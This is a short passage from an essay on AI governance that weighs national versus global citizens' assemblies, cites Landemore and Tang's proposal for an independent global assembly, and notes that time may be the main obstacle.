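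National assemblies would leave out most of the people at risk from a global catastrophe. The Social Science Research Council, summarizing a report on citizen participation, says that evidence about AI fails to represent much of the world's population. Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign behind the report, wants to make local assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Landemore and Tang propose a global assembly independent of companies and governments. They reason that rivals would slow down if a witness they all trusted could assure them that the others were slowing down too. However, the American and Chinese governments would not have to listen to such an assembly.

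Time may be a bigger obstacle. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says a global, in-person process would be the right choice if there were a few years to spare, but there may not be. A smaller assembly needs much less time. The American one met for eight days.
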